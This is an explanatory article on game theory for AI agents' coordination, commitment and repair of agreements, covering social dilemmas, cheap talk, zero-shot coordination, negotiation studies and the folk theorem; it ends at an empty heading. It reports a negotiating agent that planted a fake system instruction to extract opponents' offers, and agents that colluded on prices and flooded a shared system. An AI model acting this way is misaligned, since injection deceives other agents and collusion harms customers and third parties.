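# How AI agents can coordinate, commit and repair broken agreements

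## Why agents fail to reach or keep agreements that would benefit them all

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal on somebody's behalf and chooses its own steps, such as ordering parts, booking rooms or bidding for computing time. Agents working for different people have begun to deal with one another, and their goals usually overlap only partly. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains why two such agents can miss an agreement that would benefit both. It also explains when they can reach the agreement, keep it, and return to it after one of them has broken it.

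Two manufacturers might each run a purchasing agent that gets prices from the same supplier's quotation service, which can answer only so many requests a minute. If both agents request only the quotes they need, both get them promptly. If one agent floods the service, it gets its own quotes sooner and leaves the other company waiting. If both flood it, both companies wait. The companies would do better with a rule against requesting more than they need than with no rule, but each would do better still by breaking the rule while the other kept it.

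The case is invented but plausible. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (Tewolde) describes platforms where independently deployed agents buy services from one another and share resources, while the platform's designer has little control over the agents' objectives. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the more everyday example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest.

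An agreement between the two purchasing agents can fail at three points. The first is coordination, because they may never settle on a joint plan. They could each send fifty requests a minute or take alternate minutes, but either plan works only if both agents follow it. The second is commitment. Once they settle on fifty each, either agent would gain by sending eighty, so the agreement needs some form of commitment, meaning a restriction on an agent's own future actions that others can rely on because the agent can't break it or would lose something by doing so. The third is repair. If the agreement holds for a month and one agent then goes over its limit for a minute, the two may be unable to get back to fifty each.

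### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study the commitment problem with a table of payoffs. The one below comes from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares ways to give language models an incentive to cooperate. Here, "cooperate" means showing restraint and "defect" means flooding the service. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
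|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player starts with 1. A player who cooperates gives up 1, and the other player receives 2. If both cooperate, each gives up 1 and receives 2, and so ends with 2.

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is therefore strictly dominant, meaning that it gives A a higher payoff whatever B does. Forecasting B's choice accurately doesn't help A. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability p, A's expected payoff is 2p from cooperating and 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of p. B has the same payoffs, so both defect and both get 1.

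That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone: either player that switched to cooperating would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation isn't one, since either player could switch and go from 2 to 3. Yet moving both players from defection to cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Here it doubles the payoff of each. A game with this structure, where each player gains by not cooperating and all do better if all cooperate, is a social dilemma. (The "all" covers only the players. Two sellers who agree to keep prices up are also solving a social dilemma, at their customers' expense.)

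### The stag hunt

Coordination can fail even when nobody has a reason to cheat. In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can settle for a hare alone. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, use these payoffs:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **A hunts hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

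If A is sure that B will hunt stag, A's best choice is to hunt stag too. But both hunting hare is also a Nash equilibrium, so A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to hunt stag. If that probability is p, hunting stag is worth p − 1.2(1 − p) to A, which is more than the hare's 0 only if p is above 6/11, or about 55%. Two hunters who each think the other is 50% likely to hunt stag will therefore both reasonably hunt hare. The purchasing agents would face a game like this if their companies were considering a new ordering system that pays off only when both adopt it.

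Even capable models have trouble coordinating. When Tewolde and colleagues had language models play a stag hunt, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o regularly missed the better equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues produced a starker failure between agents with exactly the same aim. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian rule of pulling to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The result shows that two agents can block an emergency vehicle even when each follows a good convention, but we can infer little from it about how often agents would clash on real roads, because the experimenters chose the conflicting rules.

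### What talk can and cannot fix

Communication affects the two games very differently. Game theorists use "cheap talk" to mean messages that bind nobody and don't directly change anyone's payoff. In the stag hunt, one such message may be enough to get both players to hunt stag. If A announces "stag" and B believes it, B's best reply is to hunt stag, and A then does best by doing what it announced. Dafoe and colleagues call such a message self-committing.

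In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose A promises to cooperate. If B believes A, it expects 2 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it defects. If B doesn't believe A, it expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it still defects. More information wouldn't change this, because neither player lacks any.

A stronger device, in which A irrevocably and publicly binds itself to cooperate, also fails, because B can still defect and get 3. Dafoe and colleagues point out that it would work for A to make a conditional commitment, binding itself to cooperate if and only if B does. B then chooses between 2 and 1, so it cooperates out of self-interest. Dafoe and colleagues add that conditional commitments are typically much harder to construct than unconditional ones, probably because a party has to tie itself to a whole pattern of behaviour. In an afternoon, a company can delete its agent's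 ability to send more than fifty requests a minute. To make the limit depend on what a rival's agent is doing, the company needs a way to observe the rival, and the rival needs a way to check that the rule is in force.

One way to try to avoid these failures is to build agents that care about the other side's payoff. Tewolde grants that prosocial instructions and training can help where providers and users choose to deploy them, but argues that an open platform can't count on every participant doing so, or on the instructions surviving pressure to earn more. The payoff table supports his argument, since a kind agent that meets an unkind one gets 0. Hammond and colleagues also doubt that anyone can always adjust the objectives of other people's agents, but they think developers might at least train out traits that feed conflict, such as vengefulness. Without prompting to be kind, the recent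 language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested almost always defect when they play a social dilemma once. The alternative is to leave the agents' goals alone and change the game they play.

### Agreements over time

The oldest such change is to repeat the game. The continuation probability, δ, is the chance that another round follows the current one. The main *CoopEval* experiments use δ = 0.8, so a game lasts 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 rounds on average. When δ is high enough, the prospect of losing future cooperation can outweigh the extra point from defecting now, as the folk theorem makes precise.

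That fear has to rest on something the other player would really do. Suppose B has kept to its limit and A is about to choose. If A floods the service, B can file a complaint that suspends both accounts and lowers each company's payoff by 2. If A expects the complaint, it compares 2 for restraint with 3 − 2 = 1 for flooding, and holds back. B never has to file, so these strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But once A has flooded the service, B has 0 and filing would leave it with −2. B would let the matter drop, and A can work that out. A subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such empty threats because it must remain a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points the players never expect to reach.

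Repetition also raises the problem of repair, because the companies keep interacting after a breach. Suppose B's software retries some failed requests and exceeds its limit for one round. A, which kept to its own limit, gets 0 instead of 2. If A responds by flooding and B does the same, each company gets 1 a round from then on instead of 2. At δ = 0.8 an average of four more rounds follow, so each loses about 4 points, twice what A lost in the breach. But if A never responds, B may start exceeding its limit on purpose.

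AI agents also have quarrels like this. Hammond and colleagues report on GovSim, a 2024 benchmark by Piatti and others in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Hammond and colleagues discuss this result alongside earlier work on learning agents in similar dilemmas, and describe a common pattern in which one agent takes too much, the others respond by taking more, and the resource collapses sooner. The models tested are now old, and a collapse alone doesn't show whether the agents acted in bad faith or miscalculated. Much of the work of repairing an agreement is finding out which happened.

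### Where the field came from

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which computer programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. A very short program, tit-for-tat, was particularly effective. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Over the following decades, researchers replaced the hand-written programs with learning algorithms, and recently with language models.

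A 2020 agenda by Dafoe and colleagues made "Cooperative AI" the name of a research programme. They objected that AI research had won its fame in chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss and neither can benefit from cooperating. By their rough count, about 10–15% of machine-learning papers' citations of multi-agent work were to work on games of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics. They grouped what agents need to cooperate into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. The agenda led to a $15 million foundation for the work, according to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a notice from GovAI, the research centre to which Dafoe belonged.

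*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) proposed a game theory specifically for highly advanced AI agents. A 2025 Cooperative AI Foundation report by Hammond and colleagues shifted the focus from opportunities to dangers. It distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals miss an outcome they would all prefer; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they shouldn't.

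### How software agents differ from human players

Game theorists developed most of these ideas with people, firms and states in mind. In a talk with the same title as the 2023 paper, Conitzer argued that the usual notion of an agent in AI is too anthropomorphic, and that the differences between AI systems and people might help AI systems avoid what he called "tragedies of algorithmic interaction". Some of these differences do help, but others make agreements harder to keep.

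Because software can be copied, the two purchasing agents may well be the same commercial model under different instructions, and Hammond and colleagues expect such meetings between near-copies to be common. Some decision theorists think this changes the prisoner's dilemma altogether. Let q be the chance that agent B makes the same choice as agent A. For A, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q, so cooperating is better when q exceeds three quarters. The standard reply is that A's choice doesn't cause B's, and that defecting still earns A 1 more whatever B does. Even those who accept the argument for cooperating need a trustworthy estimate of q. Tewolde reports that language models cooperate more when told that their partner is similar, but that it matters little whether the similarity score came from a meaningful evaluation or a random control.

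Copying also selects for defectors when nothing restrains defection, because defectors then earn more and people will run more copies of the agents that earn more.

Developers can let others inspect an agent's code more fully than anyone can inspect a human negotiator's intentions. An agent whose code the other side can read might be able to make the kind of conditional commitment needed in the prisoner's dilemma. Most results of this kind remain theoretical, as Hammond and colleagues note, and a language model's weights are much harder to interpret than a written rule.

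An operator can also reset an agent to an earlier state, or retrain it. Unlike a person who breaks a promise, an agent restored from last week's backup has no record of the breach or the punishment that followed, and it may return under another name. Retraining may replace the version that agreed to fifty requests a minute by next month. Any record of the agreement then has to be kept outside the agent, in a log, a contract or a verified identity.

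Finally, an agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose goals it serves. The 2s and 3s in the table are the companies' payoffs. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the "vertical" problem of getting a machine to do what its principal wants from the "horizontal" problem of reconciling several principals. Solving the vertical problem completely does not solve the horizontal one. A perfectly loyal purchasing agent still floods the service, because flooding serves its company. Acting for a principal also complicates repair. When an agent exceeds its limit, the cause may be a faulty program or an order from its company, and fixing the program won't stop a company that meant to cheat.

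## How agents settle on a joint plan

The simplest way for the two purchasing agents to agree on a plan is for one to announce what it will do and the other to plan around that. This helps only if the listener has a reason to believe the announcement. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests for when the listener has such a reason.

### When an announcement is believable

A message is self-committing if the speaker does best by carrying it out once the listener believes it, as with the announcement "stag" in the previous section. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true, and only then, so the speaker has no reason to lie.

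A promise to cooperate in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma fails both tests. It isn't self-committing, because A gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever B believes. It isn't self-signalling either, because even if A plans to defect, it wants B to cooperate, which would raise A's payoff from 1 to 3. Honest and dishonest agents would send the same message, so B learns nothing from it.

In the stag hunt, "I will hunt stag" is self-committing and, just barely, self-signalling. If A secretly plans to hunt hare, it gets 0 whatever B does, so it gains nothing by misleading B.

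That depends on a hare being worth the same whatever the other hunter does. Farrell and Rabin discuss a version by the game theorist Robert Aumann in which it isn't. Two stag hunters get 9 each, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. A hare hunter gets 7 if the other also hunts hares but 8 if the other hunts stag, because there is no competition for the hares. A message promising to hunt stag is still self-committing (9 against 8), but a player who plans to hunt hares now gains a point by persuading the other to hunt stag. Aumann concluded that talk would achieve nothing in this game. Farrell and Rabin found his argument forceful but still suspected that talk would help a good deal. It would have to make the hunters very confident in each other, because hunting stag is the better choice only if the other hunter is more than 87.5% likely to do the same, compared with about 55% in the earlier version.

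Both tests assume that the listener understands the words. In theory, B can always treat A's messages as noise. A then has no reason to choose them carefully, so B is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin thought this was absurd for people, who share a language and start from the literal meaning. Language models also share a language, but agents that learn a game from scratch don't, and they may come to use the same signal to mean different things.

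Talk can also fail when both agents announce their plans at once. Suppose the purchasing agents agree to use alternate minutes, and each announces that it will take the even ones. Either message would be credible alone, but together they don't settle which agent gets the even minutes. If each agent picks again at random, the chance that they are still stuck halves with every round and is about 3% after five.

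This works only if neither agent cares which minutes it gets. If the even minutes are slightly better, each agent has a reason to hold out for them. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied firms deciding which of them should enter a market with room for only one. He showed that talk helps such firms coordinate, but can't coordinate them completely if their interests conflict even slightly. A fixed rule, such as giving the even minutes to the older account, may then work better than discussion.

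### Conventions between strangers

A rule like that is a convention, an arbitrary choice that works because everyone makes it. Agents that train together pick up conventions easily, but they have trouble coordinating with an agent trained elsewhere.

The usual way to train a game-playing agent is self-play, in which one learning program controls all the players and improves them together. Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. In a cooperative game, though, it rewards any private code the players happen to develop. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. They score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point, and the tenth is worth 0.9.

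A self-play agent settles on one of the 1-point levers and scores a perfect 1 with itself. Another developer's agent settles on its own favourite among the nine, so the two match one time in nine and average about 0.11. They would do far better with the 0.9 lever, the only one that both can single out without having met. (If they could talk, one would simply name a 1-point lever.)

Agents trained with other-play, a method that Hu and colleagues proposed, learn to choose the 0.9 lever. Write J(π₁, π₂) for the expected score when the players follow strategies π₁ and π₂. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a random relabelling of the game that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, the relabellings shuffle the nine 1-point levers. "Pull lever 3" then scores only 1/9 on average, because the partner's lever 3 could be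 any of the nine, while the 0.9 lever is not shuffled and still scores 0.9. In training, the developer gives each player a differently shuffled copy of the game in every episode, so agents gain nothing from conventions based on arbitrary labels.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and give each other hints about colour or rank. Shuffling the colours leaves the game unchanged. For each method, the researchers trained 12 agents separately, varying the network design and the random starting point, and then paired them up. Two of the methods also trained agents to predict whether a card was playable.

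| Training method | Score with itself | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the middle column don't indicate the problems in the right-hand column. In one mismatched pair, an agent used a certain colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took it to mean "play the second card".

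Twenty members of a board-game club then played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent, averaging 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with versions of itself that differed only in their random starting point, so a high score with near-copies is weak evidence that an agent will play well with people.

Hu and colleagues acknowledged limits to other-play. The developer has to tell the program which relabellings leave the game unchanged, and some private codes survive the shuffling. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play the fifth card". The guarantee also holds only if the stranger's developer chose other-play too, which moves the need for an agreement from the agents to their developers.

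Even if two developers both use other-play, their agents may fail to coordinate. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved that other-play can leave several best strategies that are incompatible with one another, and that it doesn't choose between them consistently. Suppose the lever game had one lever that paid 0.9 for certain and another that paid 1.8 on the toss of a coin. Each stands out and is worth 0.9 on average, so the two agents could settle on different levers and never match. Treutlein and colleagues added a tie-breaking rule and proved that the result was optimal for their formal version of the problem. But an arbitrary tie-breaking rule is the kind of convention that strangers were supposed to do without. They concluded that the formal problem didn't capture what researchers wanted, which seems right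 to me only in the sense that no method can create common ground where there is none.

### Many copies of one model

Unlike strangers, copies of the same language model tend to make the same choice, even when they need to make different ones. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents came online at the same time to build a computer game together. Each could create a branch, a separately named working copy of the code, and 18 chose the name "mvp-game-loop".

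Identical agents have an advantage when a plan needs everyone to do the same thing, such as driving on the right. If the plan needs them to split up, as with alternate minutes, they collide unless something tells them apart, such as an account number or a random draw. If each agent independently picks option i with probability pᵢ, two agents match with probability Σpᵢ². For ten levers that all look alike, that is 10%. Among Anthropic's 30 agents, about 35% of all possible pairs matched on that one branch name, although they could have typed almost anything. That would have been a good result if their task had been to meet on a branch without talking.

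Agents that can talk to each other don't always use that ability to choose different projects. When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to each make something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could communicate.

Another experiment resembled the purchasing agents' problem. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They set up programs that queried the system 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Agents that are alike can also coordinate in ways that nobody outside the group wants. When Anthropic's agents played competing sellers, they matched one another's prices to the penny.

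Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than this, since they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on its Claude models. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would.

Copies of a model do better when their work doesn't depend on one another's. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, and some built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Agents working separately found 21, but they used about a quarter of the computation and were told to search only the core code. Within the core code, the two approaches found roughly as many flaws for the same amount of computation. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the agents with the forum did better mostly because they could choose where to look.

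Building a game is harder, because one agent's change can break another's. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours on a text-based fantasy game, and compared five models by the share of proposed code changes that the agents merged into the main version. The share fell as the swarms grew, most steeply for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In swarms of 80, agents on these two models proposed 876 and 980 changes and left most unresolved, often because the changes conflicted, while agents on the newer models merged most of theirs.

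Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents achieved high merge rates largely by avoiding each other's files, with the typical agent writing nearly all of the code in its own. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a relatively large amount of shared work. Dividing up the files is a good joint plan, much like alternate minutes, as long as the project divides cleanly. But a high merge rate doesn't show that the agents made anything good. All the games were bad, and it made little difference whether Anthropic assigned teams, appointed one agent as chief executive or let the agents organise themselves.

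### Bargaining over the terms

Agents whose interests differ also have to decide who gives up what. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues studied this in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026), using a competition modelled on Axelrod's tournaments. Entrants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then took part in over 180,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini.

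The agents haggled over the price of a chair, where one side's gain is the other's loss. They also negotiated a tenancy and a job offer, where both sides can gain by giving way on the issues they care about less. Vaccaro and colleagues measured how much value an agent claimed for itself, how much the pair created together, how the other agent rated the experience, and how many turns the pair needed to agree. Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy.

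Warm agents reached more deals, and in negotiations with several issues they also earned more points for themselves and created more value overall. Among the negotiations that ended in a deal, however, Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents earned fewer points and dominant agents earned more. Warmth therefore seems to have helped mainly by preventing walkouts. To illustrate with invented numbers, an agent that reaches a deal in 90% of its negotiations and earns 5 points per deal averages 4.5 points per negotiation, while one that reaches a deal in half of them and earns 7 points per deal averages 3.5.

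One entry, "The Art of the Deal", was instructed to use ruthless tactics and disregard fairness. According to MIT Sloan (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" was instructed to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal, and it did both well. The overall winner, "NegoMate", worked through its goals, priorities and walk-away point before bargaining.

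A less friendly entry, "Inject+Voss", sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list their offers, from opening to final, and told them it wouldn't see the answers. It was among the best at claiming value, but its opponents' ratings put it in the bottom 12% of agents. The trick shows that an agent can lose a negotiation by revealing its limits, even if it otherwise bargains well.

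The evidence for warmth is weaker than it looks from the number of negotiations. Entrants wrote their own instructions, and those who wrote warm ones may also have written better ones in other ways. The overall ranking gave credit for pleasing the other side, which favours warm agents by design, though their higher rate of deals doesn't depend on that. The same model also played every part, so the results may not hold for other models, since Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes wide differences in negotiating skill between AI agents.

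Aggression can also succeed under other rules. In the multi-player bargaining games of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), statistical agents built for the task earned more than either people or language models, even though the other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. A rejection probably does less harm when the player can make another offer than when the other side leaves for good. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, cautioned Walsh that a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however coldly the other side treats it.

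Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that they studied only one-off negotiations. Each ended with a deal or a walkout, so no agent had to decide whether to honour an agreement.

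## Repeated play and what the folk theorem guarantees

Agents that will meet again can enforce an agreement themselves, because each can stop cooperating if the other breaks it. The bluntest way to do this is grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until either player defects and then defecting forever.

### When cooperation pays

Suppose both purchasing agents follow grim trigger in the reference payoff table, and another round follows each one with probability δ. The second round then takes place with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on. If A never defects, it expects

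2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

If A defects now, it gets 3 once, and both agents defect from then on:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. If A defects, it gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so cooperating is at least as good only if A expects at least one later round on average.

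| δ | Average number of rounds | A always cooperates | A defects now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 40 | 22 |

Waiting doesn't make defection more attractive, because the expected number of remaining rounds is always the same. The threat is also credible, because after a defection each agent expects the other to defect forever, so it gets 1 a round by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So two grim-trigger strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium here.

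In some games, a player has no reason to carry out its threat to punish. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2018), in *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games*, give an example in which a player loses 2 a round by punishing the other player but only 1 by letting the other player exploit it. Similarly, B had no reason to file the complaint that suspended both accounts.

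When δ is below 1/2, no other strategy can sustain cooperation in the reference game. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) describes a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold, below which the only equilibrium is to defect in every round.

### The theorem

The folk theorem extends the grim trigger result from one agreement in one game to a huge range of agreements in almost any game. It got its name because game theorists knew versions of it long before anyone published one. Stating Fudenberg and Maskin's version requires three definitions.

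A player's average payoff is its expected total multiplied by 1 − δ, which puts it on the same scale as a single round's payoff. Permanent cooperation, for example, has an average payoff of 2.

A combination of payoffs is feasible if the players can get it on average by mixing the outcomes in the table. If the agents take turns flooding the service, each gets 3 half the time and 0 the other half, so an average payoff of 1.5 each is feasible.

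A player's minmax level is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it makes its best reply to what they do. In the reference table it is 1, since A can always get at least 1 by defecting and B can hold A to 1 by defecting too.

Now take any feasible combination that gives each player strictly more than its minmax level. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that in a two-player game there is some threshold below 1 such that, for every δ above it, the repeated game has a subgame perfect equilibrium with exactly those average payoffs. With three or more players, they proved the same result on the condition that the set of such combinations has as many dimensions as there are players. (They let players base their choices on a public random draw. Without one, the players may only be able to get very close to the chosen payoffs.)

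The dimension condition makes it possible to give players a reason to punish an offender. Two players can punish each other at the same time and then return to the agreement. With three, there may be no set of actions that keeps all their payoffs low at once, so two may have to punish the third even though this lowers their own payoffs. They need a reward for doing so, which the group can provide only if it can raise their payoffs without also raising the offender's.

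Fudenberg and Maskin give a game in which the folk theorem fails without the dimension condition. Three players each choose one of two options, and all get 1 if they all match and 0 otherwise. Any two can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options, so without the condition the theorem would allow average payoffs just above 0. But no subgame perfect equilibrium gives less than 1/4. At least two of the three players must choose the same option with probability at least 1/2, so the remaining player can match them both at least a quarter of the time. Let w be the worst average payoff in any equilibrium. That player can get at least 1/4 now and at least w afterwards, so w must be at least (1 − δ)/4 + δw, which means w is at least 1/4. The players can't threaten anyone with less, because all three always get the same payoff. Agents that serve the same company might also share payoffs, but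 this would rule out only some bad outcomes for them and wouldn't stop them cooperating.

### Too many equilibria

Fudenberg and Maskin showed which equilibria exist, but not which one the players will choose. Permanent defection is still an equilibrium for every δ, because the best reply to an agent that always defects is to always defect.

Unfair agreements can be equilibria too. Suppose both agents cooperate for three rounds, then A floods the service for two rounds while B holds back, and the cycle repeats. A averages about 2.4 and B about 1.2 when δ is close to 1. B still does better than under permanent defection, so the threat of grim trigger can stop it from deviating. This cycle needs δ to be about 0.92 or more, because B must endure two bad rounds before it benefits again.

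Repetition therefore replaces a commitment problem with a coordination problem. Suppose δ is 0.8 and each agent chooses between grim trigger and permanent defection. Their expected totals are:

| | B follows grim trigger | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows grim trigger** | 10, 10 | 4, 7 |
| **A always defects** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

This is a stag hunt. If p is the probability that B follows grim trigger, A should follow it too when p is at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is 25% here. The threshold falls to about 5% at δ = 0.95, but at δ = 0.5, the minimum for sustaining cooperation, A has to be certain that B will follow it. Cooperation is much less risky when δ is higher than that minimum.

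The agents could announce their strategies, but this is the kind of stag hunt that worried Aumann. A promise to cooperate is self-committing, but it is not self-signalling because even an agent that plans to defect gains by persuading the other to follow grim trigger. The defector then gets 7 instead of 5.

An agent that thinks the other player is equally likely to use grim trigger or permanent defection should choose grim trigger if δ is above 2/3. Game theorists call the better choice when the two are equally likely risk-dominant. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) reports that noisy independent learning tends to select the risk-dominant equilibrium over one with higher payoffs. But actual learners have many more than two strategies to choose from, so they may not find grim trigger or permanent defection.

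### A known last round

The theorem assumes that the players never reach a round they know to be the last. If the game lasts exactly five rounds and both agents know it, both defect in the fifth because they have no later cooperation to protect. Cooperating in the fourth round can't change what happens in the fifth, so they defect in the fourth as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, and each agent ends up with 5 points instead of 10. It also applies if the game might stop early but can't continue past a known date.

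AI deployments often have such dates. A contract expires, or a provider announces when it will retire a model. But the game can continue after one agent's service ends if its company passes the record of past dealings to a successor.

The unravelling also depends on the one-shot game having only one equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin mention work showing that agreements can survive a fixed end when the game has several. For example, the purchasing agents might plan to adopt a joint ordering system after their last shared minute. Each could then threaten to stay out of the system if the other flooded the service. Staying out together is an equilibrium of that later game, so the threat would be credible.

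Limited memory is another way to stop the unravelling. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) cites several results, including one Abraham Neyman published in 1985, showing that players with limited resources can cooperate in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A plays 1,000 rounds against grim trigger, and A's program has fewer than 1,000 internal states. If it cooperates for the first 999 rounds, it must return in the last round to a state it has already been in, so it cooperates again. It could defect in round 999, but would then get 3 + 1 in the last two rounds, no more than the 2 + 2 it gets by cooperating.

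This seems unlikely to help much with modern agents, because a program needs only 20 bits to count to a million, and an agent can check the date.

Doubt about the other player is more promising. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson proposed that players might cooperate in a finite game if each thought the other could be unusual in some way. Fudenberg and Maskin turned this idea into a general theorem, and their argument works as follows in the reference game. Suppose each agent believes there is a 1% chance that the other's developer has hard-coded grim trigger. With r rounds left, A gets at most 3 + (r − 1), or r + 2, if it defects now. If A follows grim trigger, it gets 2r against a hard-coded partner and at least r − 1 against any other. It should therefore cooperate if

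0.01 × 2r + 0.99 × (r − 1) ≥ r + 2,

which holds when r is at least 299. In a game of 1,000 rounds, two self-interested agents can thus cooperate for at least the first 702. If the chance is 10%, they need only 29 remaining rounds.

This doesn't reduce the number of equilibria in general. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that varying the kind of oddity players suspect can support roughly the same range of outcomes as in a game without a fixed end. Transparency can also make cooperation unravel again, because the doubt disappears if the companies let each other inspect their agents and both turn out to be ordinary payoff-maximisers.

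### Patience, memory and known payoffs

Economists usually treat δ as a measure of patience. In *Repeated games for multiagent systems*, Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013) prefer to treat it, for artificial agents, as the probability that the game continues, since a machine can always break down and has no particular reason to value the future as people do. The company an agent works for may still be impatient, in which case the company's patience and the chance of another round both matter.

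Agents that meet every minute should easily have a high enough δ. If B takes k rounds to discover that A is flooding the service, A gains 1 in each of those rounds, and the condition for cooperation becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/2. If there is a 1% chance each day that the two companies stop dealing with each other, B could take more than two months to notice and A would still do better to cooperate. This assumes that B eventually finds out for certain. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extends the theorem to noisy public evidence, mainly on the condition that the evidence can distinguish one player's deviations from another's.

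Grim trigger also needs only one bit of memory, to record whether anyone has ever defected. In their paper on computing equilibria, Burkov and Chaib-draa describe a theorem by Kalai and Stanford showing that a program with finitely many states can approximate any subgame perfect equilibrium as closely as desired. Keeping the record safe is harder for AI agents. Suppose the agents share a log that an outage wipes with probability f each round, and they go back to cooperating whenever it is blank. Cooperation then requires δ(1 − f) ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.8, the agreement survives if f is at most 37.5%.

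A more serious difficulty is that the theorem assumes everyone knows the payoffs and that they stay the same. Suppose a rush order makes flooding the service unusually valuable to A for one minute. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 to A and defecting is worth the value of that minute plus 4, so A defects if the minute is worth more than 6. B may not know about the order, and A's company has a commercial reason not to disclose it, so B can't tell in advance whether its threat is strong enough.

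The theorem also assumes that the same players keep meeting. If A could move on to a new partner after every breach, nobody who had seen the breach would be there to punish it.

### Finding an equilibrium

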